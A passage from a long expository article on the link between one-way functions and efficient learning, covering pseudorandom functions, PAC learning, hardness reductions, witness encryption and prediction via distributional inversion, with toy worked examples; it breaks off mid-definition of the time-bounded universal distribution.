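# The duality between cryptography and efficient learning

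## What are one-way functions, and what does it mean to learn efficiently?

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on such functions, because a cipher has to be quick to use with the key and infeasible to break without it. Learning from data is also an attempt at reversal, since a learner sees some of the output of an unknown process and tries to work back to a rule that predicts the rest. Theorems make this connection precise. If one-way functions exist, there are simple rules that no efficient learner can learn from examples. If they don't exist, an efficient learner can predict almost anything that an efficient process generates.

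Goldberg and Kabanets (2025), in *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning*, call cryptography and learning "two sides of the same coin". Leslie Valiant observed a link in the 1984 paper that gave computational learning its standard definition. He noted that easy learning would rule out pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions that pass for random ones. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can predict how efficiently generated data will continue. Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton built on that work in 1993 and proved that an attacker can break all private-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver share a secret, exactly when learning is easy for typical targets.

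### Efficient, negligible, typical

Complexity theorists measure running time against n, the length of the input in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it finishes within about nᶜ steps for some fixed c. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far beyond any computer. From here on, "efficient" means polynomial time, and an efficient algorithm may make random choices. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution.

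A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Cryptographers use this threshold because an attacker who repeats an attack with a negligible chance of success polynomially many times still has a negligible chance. All these definitions concern growth as n increases, so they don't determine whether a particular key length is secure.

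A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, however rare. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of inputs drawn from a given distribution. Cryptography needs hardness on average because a system that is secure for only one key in a million is useless. Whether a problem is hard on average depends on the distribution. Finding a factor of a random integer is easy at least half the time, because half of all integers are even, but factoring the product of two large random primes is believed to be hard on average for classical computers.

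### One-way functions and their relatives

Formally, f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it and, for every efficient algorithm A,

Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] is negligible,

where the probability is over a random n-bit x and A's own coin flips. A need not recover the original x, since any input with the same output counts. This clause excludes silly cases: a function that always outputs 0 hides x perfectly, but every input inverts it.

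Multiplication of two large primes is the usual example. Anyone can work out 101 × 113 = 11,413 by hand, and getting back from 11,413 to the two primes takes a search through possible divisors. With primes of 300 digits each, a laptop does the multiplication in an instant, while trial division would need something like 10³⁰⁰ steps. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. (A large quantum computer could run Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, which does.)

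The widely used RSA encryption system depends on this difficulty. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies said on December 2, 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". No AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that breaks RSA, according to Tangermann (2026) in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, whose headline claims more than the article does. Multiplication is still a candidate one-way function. If it turned out not to be one-way, the theory would still hold as long as some other function was.

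A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure G that stretches a random n-bit seed s into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. That is, for every efficient test A, the gap between Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] and Pr[A(u) = 1] is negligible, where u is a truly random string of the same length as G(s). Suppose G stretches 128 bits to a million. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, so it misses nearly all of them. G is therefore secure only against attackers with limited time, since an attacker with unlimited time could check whether a string came from G by trying every seed.

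A pseudorandom function does the same for a whole table of values. A secret n-bit key k selects a function fₖ from n-bit inputs to single bits. The attacker can ask for the value of fₖ on any inputs it chooses, and still can't tell fₖ from a function whose 2ⁿ values were all chosen by coin flips.

Each of these three objects exists if and only if the others do. For the hard steps, Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to construct generators from any one-way function, and Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions from generators. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) treats both results as standard. Because of this equivalence, a proof that learning is hard can use a pseudorandom function while assuming only that some one-way function exists.

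Parity functions show how strict these definitions are. Someone secretly picks a subset S of the positions 1 to 20, which serves as the key. The function f takes a 20-bit string and outputs 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in the positions in S, and 0 otherwise. This function is not pseudorandom, even though its outputs look like coin flips to a casual observer. For any two strings a and b, let a⊕b be the string with ones exactly where a and b differ. Then f(a⊕b) always equals f(a) + f(b) modulo 2, whereas a random function would satisfy this only half the time, so a few queries are enough to tell them apart. For the same reason, we don't get a pseudorandom generator by using S as the seed and the values of f on 40 fixed strings as the output. This generator isn't one-way either, because anyone can find a subset that fits the 40 values by solving linear equations. All this holds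 with 20 replaced by any n and 40 by 2n.

### What a learner has to do

Now take the side of a learner that sees random 20-bit strings with their labels and doesn't know S. Valiant's definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, has two parameters: an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. The learner knows a class of possible targets, here all the parity functions, and receives examples (x, f(x)) with each x from a distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ it must output a hypothesis h such that

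Pr[ h(x) = f(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε

for a fresh x from D. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 must end in a hypothesis that labels at least 95% of new strings correctly. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. It must succeed for every target in the class and, in Valiant's original version, for every D.

Theorists vary almost every part of this definition. A weak learner, for example, only has to beat a coin flip by at least 1/nᶜ for some constant c. On the parity example, 51% accuracy would be enough. Because this requirement is very weak, results that rule out even weak learning are correspondingly strong.

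A proper learner must answer in the form of the target, which here means naming a subset, while an improper learner may return any efficient program, such as a neural network. A hardness result for proper learning may therefore reflect only the restriction on format. Researchers have shown that proper learning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for various classes of functions. For improper learning of general Boolean circuits, such a proof "remains elusive", as Goldberg and Kabanets put it. The evidence that improper learning is hard comes from cryptography, since no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function, whatever form its hypothesis takes.

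Agnostic learning does not assume that some rule in the class produced the labels. Suppose someone flips each label in the example with probability 10%. The true subset now matches 90% of the labels, and no function can do better, so 95% accuracy is impossible. An agnostic learner instead has to come within ε of the best function in the class, which here means 85% accuracy with ε = 5%. It must do this for any labelled data, even if the errors follow an awkward pattern.

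Membership queries make learning easier by letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels. The learner can then identify the parity function with 20 queries, each on a string with a single 1 in a different position, because each label shows whether that position belongs to S. An attacker on a pseudorandom function has the same access, so the existence of pseudorandom functions rules out efficient learning even with queries.

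Sometimes there are no labels to predict, and the aim is to model the source of the data. A samplable distribution is one that some efficient randomised program produces. In the running example, the program flips 20 coins and appends the label, which gives a distribution over 21-bit strings. Bogdanov and Trevisan remark in *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) that one can argue that every distribution occurring "in nature" is samplable, so the restriction rules out little. The output distribution of a pseudorandom generator is also samplable.

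Distribution learning means producing, from samples, a new sampler whose output distribution is close to the original. The yardstick is total variation distance,

Δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The learner must get this distance down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Consider a lazy model of the parity data that flips a 21st coin in place of computing the label. Each bit, taken alone, has the right statistics (unless S is empty). But half of the model's strings carry a wrong label, and its distance from the truth is ½. Total variation distance takes no account of computing time. The million-bit output of the generator above is at distance almost 1 from uniform, and no efficient test can tell.

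### Few examples, too much time

None of the hardness in this subject comes from a shortage of data. Let H be a finite class of hypotheses that contains the target, and suppose the learner picks any h in H that agrees with all m of its examples. If h has error above ε, it survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This drops to δ or less once

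m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

This is the Occam bound. The number of hypotheses enters only through its logarithm, which is to say through the length of their descriptions. For the parity functions on 20 bits, |H| = 2²⁰ and ln|H| ≈ 13.9. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the bound gives m ≥ 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), or 370 examples. (It covers every distribution and is generous. With uniformly random strings, about 30 examples usually determine S.)

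Larger classes need surprisingly few additional examples. For the class of all 8,000-bit programs (about a page of text) that finish within a set time, ln|H| ≈ 5,545. About 111,000 examples are then enough to learn any rule that one of these programs computes, and many practical datasets are larger than that.

The bound doesn't show how to find the surviving hypothesis. For 20-bit parities, a computer can try all of the roughly one million subsets. With 1,000 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, too many to try, but parities remain easy to learn because linear algebra provides a shortcut. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates for the 8,000-bit programs, which is also too many to try. If one-way functions exist, no shortcut works for general programs as their length grows, so an efficient learner can't learn from the examples that would be enough for a learner with unlimited computing power.

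### Do one-way functions exist?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because an efficient algorithm can check a proposed inverse, and if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could also find one. Proving that learning is hard would have the same consequence, because checking a short hypothesis against the data is easy, and if P equalled NP, finding one would be easy too.

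AI systems have settled many famous problems in 2026, but not P versus NP, as Fortnow (2026) noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland*. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. They proved that the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix, has no polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications. Theorists had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson's feeling that a proof is "not far".

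Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP concerns hardness in the worst case, while one-way functions require hardness on average. Whether the first implies the second is a long-standing open question. Bogdanov and Trevisan ruled out one natural approach by showing that, under standard assumptions, no reduction that fixes all its questions in advance can turn an arbitrary algorithm that does well on average into one that solves an NP-complete problem on every input.

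Hardness on average would not be enough either. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what had been proved. The worst is Pessiland, where some NP problems are hard on average but no one-way function exists. With a one-way function f, a puzzle-setter can pick x and publish f(x), which poses a hard puzzle whose answer the setter already knows. In Pessiland there are hard random puzzles, but nobody can efficiently produce one together with its solution. Cryptography is impossible there, but learning typical targets is still easy, by the 1993 equivalence.

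The equivalences between learning and cryptography have one technical qualification. A learner counts as successful if it works at every input length except finitely many, so "no efficient learner succeeds" guarantees only that each efficient learner fails at infinitely many lengths. Cryptography built from these failures is secure "infinitely often", meaning that any given attacker fails at infinitely many key lengths but may succeed at others. Real users want security at every sufficiently large length. Goldberg and colleagues adopt the weaker notion because otherwise the hardness of learning and the security of cryptography would not match exactly.

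## Why does secure cryptography imply functions that no efficient learner can learn?

Nobody can predict a truly random function at a point they haven't seen better than by guessing. No efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, and trying to predict the function is one such test, so no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function either. This is most of the proof that secure cryptography makes some functions unlearnable. The rest is building the pseudorandom function from a generator and checking how much help the learner can have before the argument fails.

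### A tree of seeds

The standard construction, from *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983), uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches an n-bit seed into 2n bits. G₀(s) and G₁(s) denote the left and right halves of G(s). The construction defines a binary tree with the secret key k at the root, in which a node labelled s has children labelled G₀(s) and G₁(s). Each input is a path down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, so the leaf for the input 101 is labelled G₁(G₀(G₁(k))). The function fₖ outputs the first bit of the leaf's label.

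A toy generator on 2-bit seeds (far too small to be secure) shows the steps. Let G(00) = 0111, G(01) = 1100, G(10) = 0001 and G(11) = 1001, and let the key be 10. On the input 101:

- The first bit is 1, so keep the right half of G(10), which is 01.
- The second bit is 0, so keep the left half of G(01), which is 11.
- The third bit is 1, so keep the right half of G(11), which is 01.

The first bit of 01 is 0, so the function's value at 101 is 0. Its values on the eight inputs from 000 to 111 are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but someone with the key can compute any one of them with 128 calls to the generator.

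To see why the result is pseudorandom, we can cut the tree at level i, filling the nodes at that level with independent random bits and running the generator only below them. Cutting at level 0 gives the real construction, with a random key at the root. Cutting at level n makes every leaf random, which gives a truly random function. If a test distinguishes these two extremes with advantage γ, it must distinguish some pair of neighbouring cuts with advantage at least γ/n.

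Neighbouring cuts differ only in certain pairs of sibling nodes, which hold the output of G on a random seed in one cut and 2n coin flips in the other. A test that makes q queries touches at most q of these pairs. If we swap these pairs one at a time, at least one swap must change the test's behaviour by at least γ/(qn), which gives a test against G. So if no test of similar running time has advantage above ε against G, none has advantage above εqn against the function, which is the bound in the lecture note *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction*. For n = 128, a million queries and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁰.

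### Turning a learner into a test

Suppose an efficient learner takes a million labelled examples of fₖ on random 128-bit inputs and returns a hypothesis h that is correct on 51% of fresh inputs. We can use this learner in a test that has access to an unknown function O, which is either fₖ for a random key or a truly random function.

1. Run the learner. Whenever it asks for an example, draw a random x and hand over (x, O(x)).
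2. Take the hypothesis h that comes back.
3. Draw one more random x. Output 1 if h(x) = O(x), and 0 otherwise.

If O is fₖ, the test outputs 1 with probability 0.51. If O is random, its value at a fresh x is a coin flip independent of h, so the test outputs 1 with probability ½. (The chance that x repeats one of the million earlier inputs is about 3 × 10⁻³³.) The advantage is therefore about 0.01, a hundred million times what the security bound allows. Checking h on 100,000 fresh inputs distinguishes the two cases more reliably. h agrees with O on about 51,000 of them when O is fₖ and about 50,000 when O is random, so a cutoff at 50,500 misidentifies O less than once in a thousand runs.

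The example assumed a learner that always succeeds. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao handle a learner that succeeds only occasionally. Their test first estimates the accuracy of the learner's hypothesis h on extra examples and outputs a coin flip if h looks no better than chance. Bad hypotheses then don't cancel the advantage gained from good ones, so the test keeps a noticeable advantage even if the learner succeeds for only a 1/nᶜ share of keys. Typical targets are therefore unlearnable, because a learner that reached 51% accuracy on more than a negligible share of keys would break the generator.

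The proof depends very little on how the learner works. The learner may make membership queries, because the test can pass them on to O. Its hypothesis h may take any form, because the test only runs h. The inputs are uniformly random, so the difficulty doesn't come from a contrived distribution.

The hypothesis h must be efficient to run. Otherwise a learner could store its examples and return the instruction "try all keys, find one that fits, and use it to answer". By the Occam bound, about 1,900 examples would be enough for 95% accuracy with a 128-bit key, but each prediction would take up to 2¹²⁸ trials. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a limit on the time for evaluating hypotheses, every class would be efficiently learnable in this empty sense.

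The proof also implies that any efficient learner for a class of functions, using queries and uniform inputs, can be used to attack every candidate pseudorandom function in that class. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys several such learners. Jeffrey Jackson's learns DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs of variables and their negations, so no DNF formula of polynomial size can compute a pseudorandom function. The tree construction needs much deeper circuits because it applies the generator n times in a row.

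### Labelled examples from a public key

Simpler classes can still be hard to learn from labelled examples alone. Kearns and Valiant showed this in 1989 using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The function to be learned is decryption. Anyone can produce a labelled example by encrypting a message of their choice with the public key and labelling the ciphertext with that message. A learner that could use these examples to label new ciphertexts correctly would break the encryption using only public information.

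Suppose RSA uses the tiny public key N = 55 and e = 3. The encryption of 7 is the remainder when 7³ = 343 is divided by 55, which is 13. The label is 1 if the message is odd and 0 if it is even, so encrypting 7 gives the example (13, 1) and encrypting 8 gives (17, 0). Werner Alexi, Benny Chor, Goldreich and Claus Schnorr had proved that anyone who can predict the last bit of an RSA message noticeably better than chance can recover the entire message, so even weak learning would break RSA.

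Kearns and Valiant also needed the target function to be simple. The private key here is d = 27, and decryption raises the ciphertext to the 27th power modulo 55, which normally takes a long chain of multiplications. They moved most of this chain into the input. Instead of 13 alone, the example lists 13 and its repeated squares modulo 55, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31. Anyone can compute these squares, so they reveal nothing new. The private key then only determines which of the listed numbers to multiply. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the decryption function multiplies 13, 4, 36 and 31, and the remainder is 7 again.

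Circuits of logarithmic depth can do that multiplication, and such circuits unfold into Boolean formulas of polynomial size. A constant number of layers of threshold gates, which turn on when enough of their inputs are on, as in a simplified neural network, can also do it. Finite automata read their input once from left to right with a limited number of states, so their examples repeat the input many times, giving the automaton a new pass whenever it needs to look something up. Kearns and Valiant concluded that no efficient algorithm can even weakly learn any of these three classes if at least one of three problems is hard: inverting RSA, telling squares from non-squares modulo a product of two unknown primes, or factoring products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

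A large quantum computer would solve all three problems. Later results use problems about short vectors in lattices, for which nobody has published an efficient quantum algorithm. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, cites Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov's theorem that if such problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn even two-layer circuits that take a majority vote over threshold gates. Karchmer also shows that proofs in the style of Kearns and Valiant always yield an efficient way to draw hard-to-learn target functions at random. For RSA, drawing such a function amounts to generating a key.

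The result for the simpler targets is weaker in other respects. The inputs are ciphertexts with their squares attached, which are far from uniform strings. The result also may not hold if the learner can make queries, since a learner that can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses is an attacker who can have ciphertexts decrypted on request. Automata, for example, can be learned efficiently with membership queries, using Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm.

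### Hardness that a change of format removes

All these results assume more than P ≠ NP. They also prove more than is needed to rule out PAC learning, because a class is not PAC learnable if every efficient learner fails on at least one target, however rare. So it is natural to hope that P ≠ NP alone is enough. It is enough for proper learning, but the classic example shows that such a result may mean little.

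A three-term DNF is an OR of three ANDs. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed that learning these formulas properly is NP-hard, by encoding the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. A graph with n vertices becomes a set of labelled n-bit examples. Each vertex i gives a string whose only 0 is at position i, labelled 1. Each edge gives a string whose only 0s are at its two endpoints, labelled 0.

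If the graph has a valid colouring, let the term for red be the AND of all variables whose vertices are not red, and likewise for the other two colours. A red vertex's string satisfies the red term, because its only 0 is at a position the term ignores. An edge's string satisfies no term, because both endpoints would need to have that term's colour. So the three terms fit all the data. Conversely, given any three terms that fit, we get a valid colouring by giving each vertex the colour of a term that its string satisfies. A proper learner run on these examples with a small enough ε has to find a perfect fit if there is one, so it would solve the colouring problem.

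Now suppose the learner can answer with a 3-CNF, an AND of clauses that each have at most three literals (variables or their negations). Every three-term DNF can be written this way, because multiplying out an OR of three ANDs gives an AND of ORs, each with one literal from each term. A 3-CNF is easy to learn. The learner starts with all possible clauses, about 1.3 million for 100 variables, and crosses out each one that some positive example violates. The remaining clauses fit the data, and the Occam bound gives a sufficient number of examples. A 3-CNF may fit the examples from a graph that has no valid colouring, so finding one does not show whether the graph can be coloured.

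Blanc and colleagues mention a similar case involving halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum to a threshold. Properly learning halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1 is NP-hard, yet an efficient algorithm learns halfspaces with arbitrary weights.

### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

Applebaum and colleagues explained in 2008 why it is difficult to prove that improper learning is NP-hard. The usual proof would be a reduction, an efficient program that uses a learner to decide whether a logical formula z is satisfiable. The program writes a sampler that turns random bits r into an example X(r) and a label Y(r), gives the learner access to the sampler, and uses the hypothesis the learner returns.

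But an algorithm that inverts functions can replace the learner. To label x, it finds random bits r′ with X(r′) = x and answers Y(r′). If some rule determines the label from x, this answer is correct for every such r′. (For noisy labels, it samples many such r′ nearly uniformly and takes a majority vote over Y(r′). The ability to sample preimages this way is called distributional inversion.) This doesn't count as learning the rule, because the method needs the sampler's code, but the reduction still works because it needs only accurate predictions. So if the reduction exists and satisfiability is hard, X must be hard to invert for some formulas z.

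This gives an auxiliary-input one-way function, meaning a family of functions indexed by a public string, here z, in which each inverter fails on some members. If NP also contains a problem that is hard on average, an ordinary one-way function follows, which rules out Pessiland. Goldberg and Kabanets have since strengthened this for reductions that fix all their queries to the learner in advance. Given such a reduction, one-way functions exist (at least in the infinitely-often sense) unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Proving improper learning NP-hard in this way would therefore base cryptography on worst-case hardness, which nobody knows how to do. This makes the statement hard to prove but isn't evidence that it is false. Goldberg and Kabanets add that their theorem assumes a single reduction that works for every polynomial limit on the hypothesis's size,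 so it might not apply if each limit had a separate reduction.

Blanc and colleagues avoided the barrier by limiting the number of examples. Each target function in their class corresponds to a formula φ. On an input (φ, i), the function outputs the i-th bit of an error-correcting encoding of a satisfying assignment of φ. On inputs with any other formula, it outputs 0. Learning is easy with about n examples, because they reveal enough of the encoded assignment to reconstruct it.

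If an efficient learner needed only about log n examples, we could solve φ by feeding it inputs of the form (φ, i) and trying every possible labelling, since there are only polynomially many. With the correct labels, the hypothesis agrees with most of the encoded assignment, and decoding gives the solution. Such a learner therefore can't exist unless efficient randomised algorithms solve all of NP, even though a constant number of examples is enough for a learner with unlimited time. This is the first NP-hardness result for improper learning within the class of polynomial-size circuits, but it concerns learners with few examples. The same targets are easy to learn with more examples, which is never true of a pseudorandom function.

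### Encrypting to a puzzle

Goldberg and Kabanets show that one kind of NP-hardness for improper learning is equivalent to the existence of a cryptographic tool called witness encryption, which lets a sender encrypt a message using a puzzle instead of a key. Anyone who has a solution (a "witness") can decrypt the message, and the sender needn't know a solution or even whether there is one. If the puzzle has no solution, no efficient algorithm can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1. The definition doesn't guarantee security when a solution exists but nobody has found it.

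The learning problem in the equivalence is a yes-or-no question about a sampler of labelled examples. The answer is yes if some small circuit always predicts the label, and no if even much larger circuits do barely better than a coin flip. The problem excludes samplers in between. The reduction must turn each solvable puzzle into a yes-sampler and each unsolvable one into a no-sampler. There must also be an efficient way to convert any solution of the puzzle into a small circuit that predicts the labels.

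Suppose first that we have witness encryption. Given a puzzle z, the sampler flips a coin b, encrypts b to z, and outputs the ciphertext as an example labeled b. If z has a solution, the decryption algorithm with the solution built in is a small circuit that gets every label right. If z has no solution, a circuit that was right 51% of the time would output 1 more often on encryptions of 1 than on encryptions of 0, by at least two percentage points, which would break the encryption. This is Kearns and Valiant's idea again, with the puzzle's solution as the private key.

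In the other direction, suppose we have the reduction and want to encrypt a bit a so that anyone with a solution to the puzzle z can decrypt it. We run the reduction to get a sampler, draw one example x with its label b, and publish x and a⊕b, which is a if b is 0 and the opposite bit if b is 1. A receiver with a solution converts it into the predicting circuit, computes b from x, and recovers a. If z has no solution, b looks like a coin flip to anyone who sees only x, so a⊕b hides a.

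This appears to conflict with Applebaum and colleagues, who also argue that reductions of this simple kind would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP that most theorists believe to be infinite. Hardly anyone expects witness encryption to do that. The likely explanation is that the collapse argument replaces the learner with an all-powerful prover, so it needs a reduction that stays correct even for hypotheses that no efficient program could evaluate. The reduction from witness encryption fails for such hypotheses because one with unlimited computing power could decrypt messages locked to an unsolvable puzzle, and the reduction would then wrongly classify the puzzle as solvable.

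Cryptographers have candidate constructions of witness encryption, some based on program obfuscation, but no unconditional proof that any of them is secure. By the equivalence, anyone who believes that one is secure should also believe that improper agnostic learning is NP-hard. Proving that hardness by the same kind of reduction would give public-key encryption that is secure infinitely often, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve all of NP.

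Goldberg and Kabanets have proved a weaker statement without any assumption. They show that agnostically learning circuits of a certain polynomial size is NP-hard even if the hypothesis may be larger than the circuits it is compared with, by a factor that grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Proving that improper learning is NP-hard would require the same result for every polynomial factor.

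## Without one-way functions, how could any efficiently generated data be predicted?

Every efficient source of data is a function that turns random coin flips into output. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can find coin flips that would have produced the data seen so far. Running the source forward on those flips then gives a guess at what comes next. This is the idea behind Impagliazzo and Levin's 1990 result. For it to work, the algorithm has to find typical coin flips, not just any that fit the data, and it has to work even when the source's program is unknown.

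As before, the theorems assume that even infinitely-often one-way functions don't exist. If we assume only that ordinary one-way functions don't exist, the same predictions still work at infinitely many input lengths.

### Any input, or a typical one

Suppose a source flips ten coins and outputs a 0 whatever the result. It then outputs a 1 if all ten coins came up heads, and a 0 otherwise. An inverter given the first 0 may always return ten heads, which is a correct answer because ten heads do produce that 0. But ten heads would make the next bit a 1, and that prediction is wrong with probability 1,023/1,024.

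Prediction therefore needs distributional inversion, the nearly uniform sampling of preimages. Formally, an algorithm A does this for f if the pairs

(x, f(x)) and (A(f(x)), f(x)), with x random,

are within total variation distance 1/nᶜ of each other, for whatever constant c we need. This can be much harder than ordinary inversion. Take a one-way function g from n bits to n bits, and let f(x, w) equal x if the n-bit string w is all zeros, and g(x) otherwise. Anyone can invert f, since (z, 00…0) always maps to z. But for a typical output z, nearly all the preimages have a nonzero w, and finding one of those means inverting g.

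In 1989 Impagliazzo and Luby showed that the extra difficulty does not affect whether one-way functions exist. They constructed an ordinary one-way function from any function that is hard to invert distributionally. *Computational Two-Party Correlation* (2021) describes the result as a dichotomy: every efficient function either can be transformed into a one-way function or has a nearly uniform inverter.

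### Leaving the inverter no choice

The construction uses a random hash function h, which maps n-bit inputs to k-bit values so that any two different inputs get independent, uniformly random values. Define

g(x, h) = (f(x), h, h(x)).

This function is efficient to compute, so without one-way functions it has an ordinary inverter.

Suppose an output y has 1,000 preimages under f. We set k = 14, which gives 16,384 hash values, and pick h and a target value r at random. We then run the inverter to find an x with f(x) = y and h(x) = r. About 94% of the time, none of the preimages has the hash value r, and the inverter fails. We can detect this by checking its answer, then try again with a new h and r. When some preimage has the value r, it is usually the only one, since a given preimage shares its value with another at most about 6% of the time. The inverter then has to return that x, even if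 it would otherwise tend to return unusual inputs. Because h and r are random, each of the 1,000 preimages is almost equally likely to be returned.

This takes about 16 attempts on average. With k = 17, collisions drop below 1% and the average rises to about 130 attempts.

We don't know how many preimages y has, but we can start with k slightly above n and lower it until a noticeable share of attempts succeeds. This share also lets us estimate the number of preimages. If 6.1% of attempts succeed with 16,384 possible hash values, y must have about 1,000 preimages. Dividing the number of preimages by 2ⁿ gives the probability that f outputs y on a random input.

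The inverter has to be reliable, because successful attempts are rare and a few errors could distort them. According to *Statistical Zero Knowledge and quantum one-way functions*, an inverter for g that fails with probability at most δ²/n yields samples whose distribution is within a constant times δ of the right one. A theorem of Andrew Yao implies that such inverters exist if there are no one-way functions. If every efficient algorithm failed to invert g on a noticeable share of inputs, then inverting g on many independent inputs at once would be nearly impossible, so the function that computes g on all those inputs would be one-way.

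### Running a known source forward

Now let a source turn its coins r into blocks of data y₁, y₂, …, yₘ, and suppose we know its program. For each i there is an efficient function that maps r to the first i blocks. To predict the next block:

1. Apply the distributional inverter to the observed blocks, which gives coins r′ that fit them.
2. Run the source on r′.
3. Output block i + 1 of the result.

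This gives the right distribution, because the conditional probability of a continuation is the share of coin sequences consistent with the observed data that lead to it. If the inverter's output is within ε of uniform over those sequences, the prediction is within ε of the true conditional distribution, since processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the total variation distance between them.

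As an example, take a toy version of the random number generators in ordinary software. It uses three coin flips to choose a starting number s from 0 to 7. At each step it outputs 1 if s is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, and then replaces s by the remainder of 5s + 3 after division by 8. Starting from 3, the numbers are 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, and the output is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Suppose the output begins with a run of zeros:

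| Output so far | Starting numbers that fit | Next bit for each | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 000 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an ordinary inverter always returned 3 after the output 00, we would predict a 1 every time and be wrong in two cases out of three. A distributional inverter returns 0, 1 and 3 equally often, so its predictions have the right frequencies. After 000, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely, so no method could predict the next bit better than chance. We can write out the table for eight possible starting numbers but not for 2¹²⁸, where prediction depends on having an efficient inverter.

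### Imitating someone who has a secret

Eavesdropping is a harder version of this problem. In *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), Naor and Rothblum consider two parties, Alice and Bob, who share a secret key that lets Alice recognise Bob's messages. Eve overhears the messages and knows both parties' programs but not the key. She wants to produce a next message that Alice can't distinguish from Bob's. Bob may flip coins, keep notes and change his behaviour after every message. Naor and Rothblum call a process like Bob an adaptively changing distribution.

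Eve can invert the function from everyone's coins to the messages so far, which gives her the right probabilities for the next message, given only what she has heard. But Alice also knows the key, so she may be able to predict the next message more precisely. For example, if Bob is about to send a password that Alice already knows, Eve has no hope of guessing it until he has sent it once.

Naor and Rothblum made this precise using entropy, which measures Eve's uncertainty about the key in bits. Some keys remain possible given what she has heard. If no set of them with total probability at least 1 − δ/2 gives predictions for Bob's next message that are all within ε of each other, then hearing the message reduces the entropy by at least ε²δ/32 on average. A key of s bits has at most s bits of entropy, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Eve waits until most of the remaining keys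 give nearly the same prediction, picks one of them at random, and uses it to imitate Bob.

If Eve has unlimited time, O(s/(ε²δ²)) messages are enough for her to get within ε of the right distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. An efficient Eve also has to use an inverter to test whether the remaining keys agree. Her test can reliably separate predictions that are ε/2 away from her average only from those within ε²/36 of it, and this imprecision raises the bound to O(s/(ε⁴δ²)). Naor and Rothblum also proved that for some versions of Bob, Eve needs on the order of 1/δ + s/ε messages, however much computing power she has. In PAC learning, by contrast, the number of examples grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

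In this comparison, Alice knows the key but not the results of Bob's later coin flips. A stricter standard would be impossible to meet, because Bob could flip a coin today, keep the result secret, and announce it tomorrow.

### A random program as the source

Eve still needs to know Bob's program. Impagliazzo and Levin's approach removes this requirement by treating the data as the output of a random program. Fix a universal computer U, which can run any program, and give it t random bits as its program. The time-bounded universal distribution Qᵗ is the distribution of what it prints within t steps:

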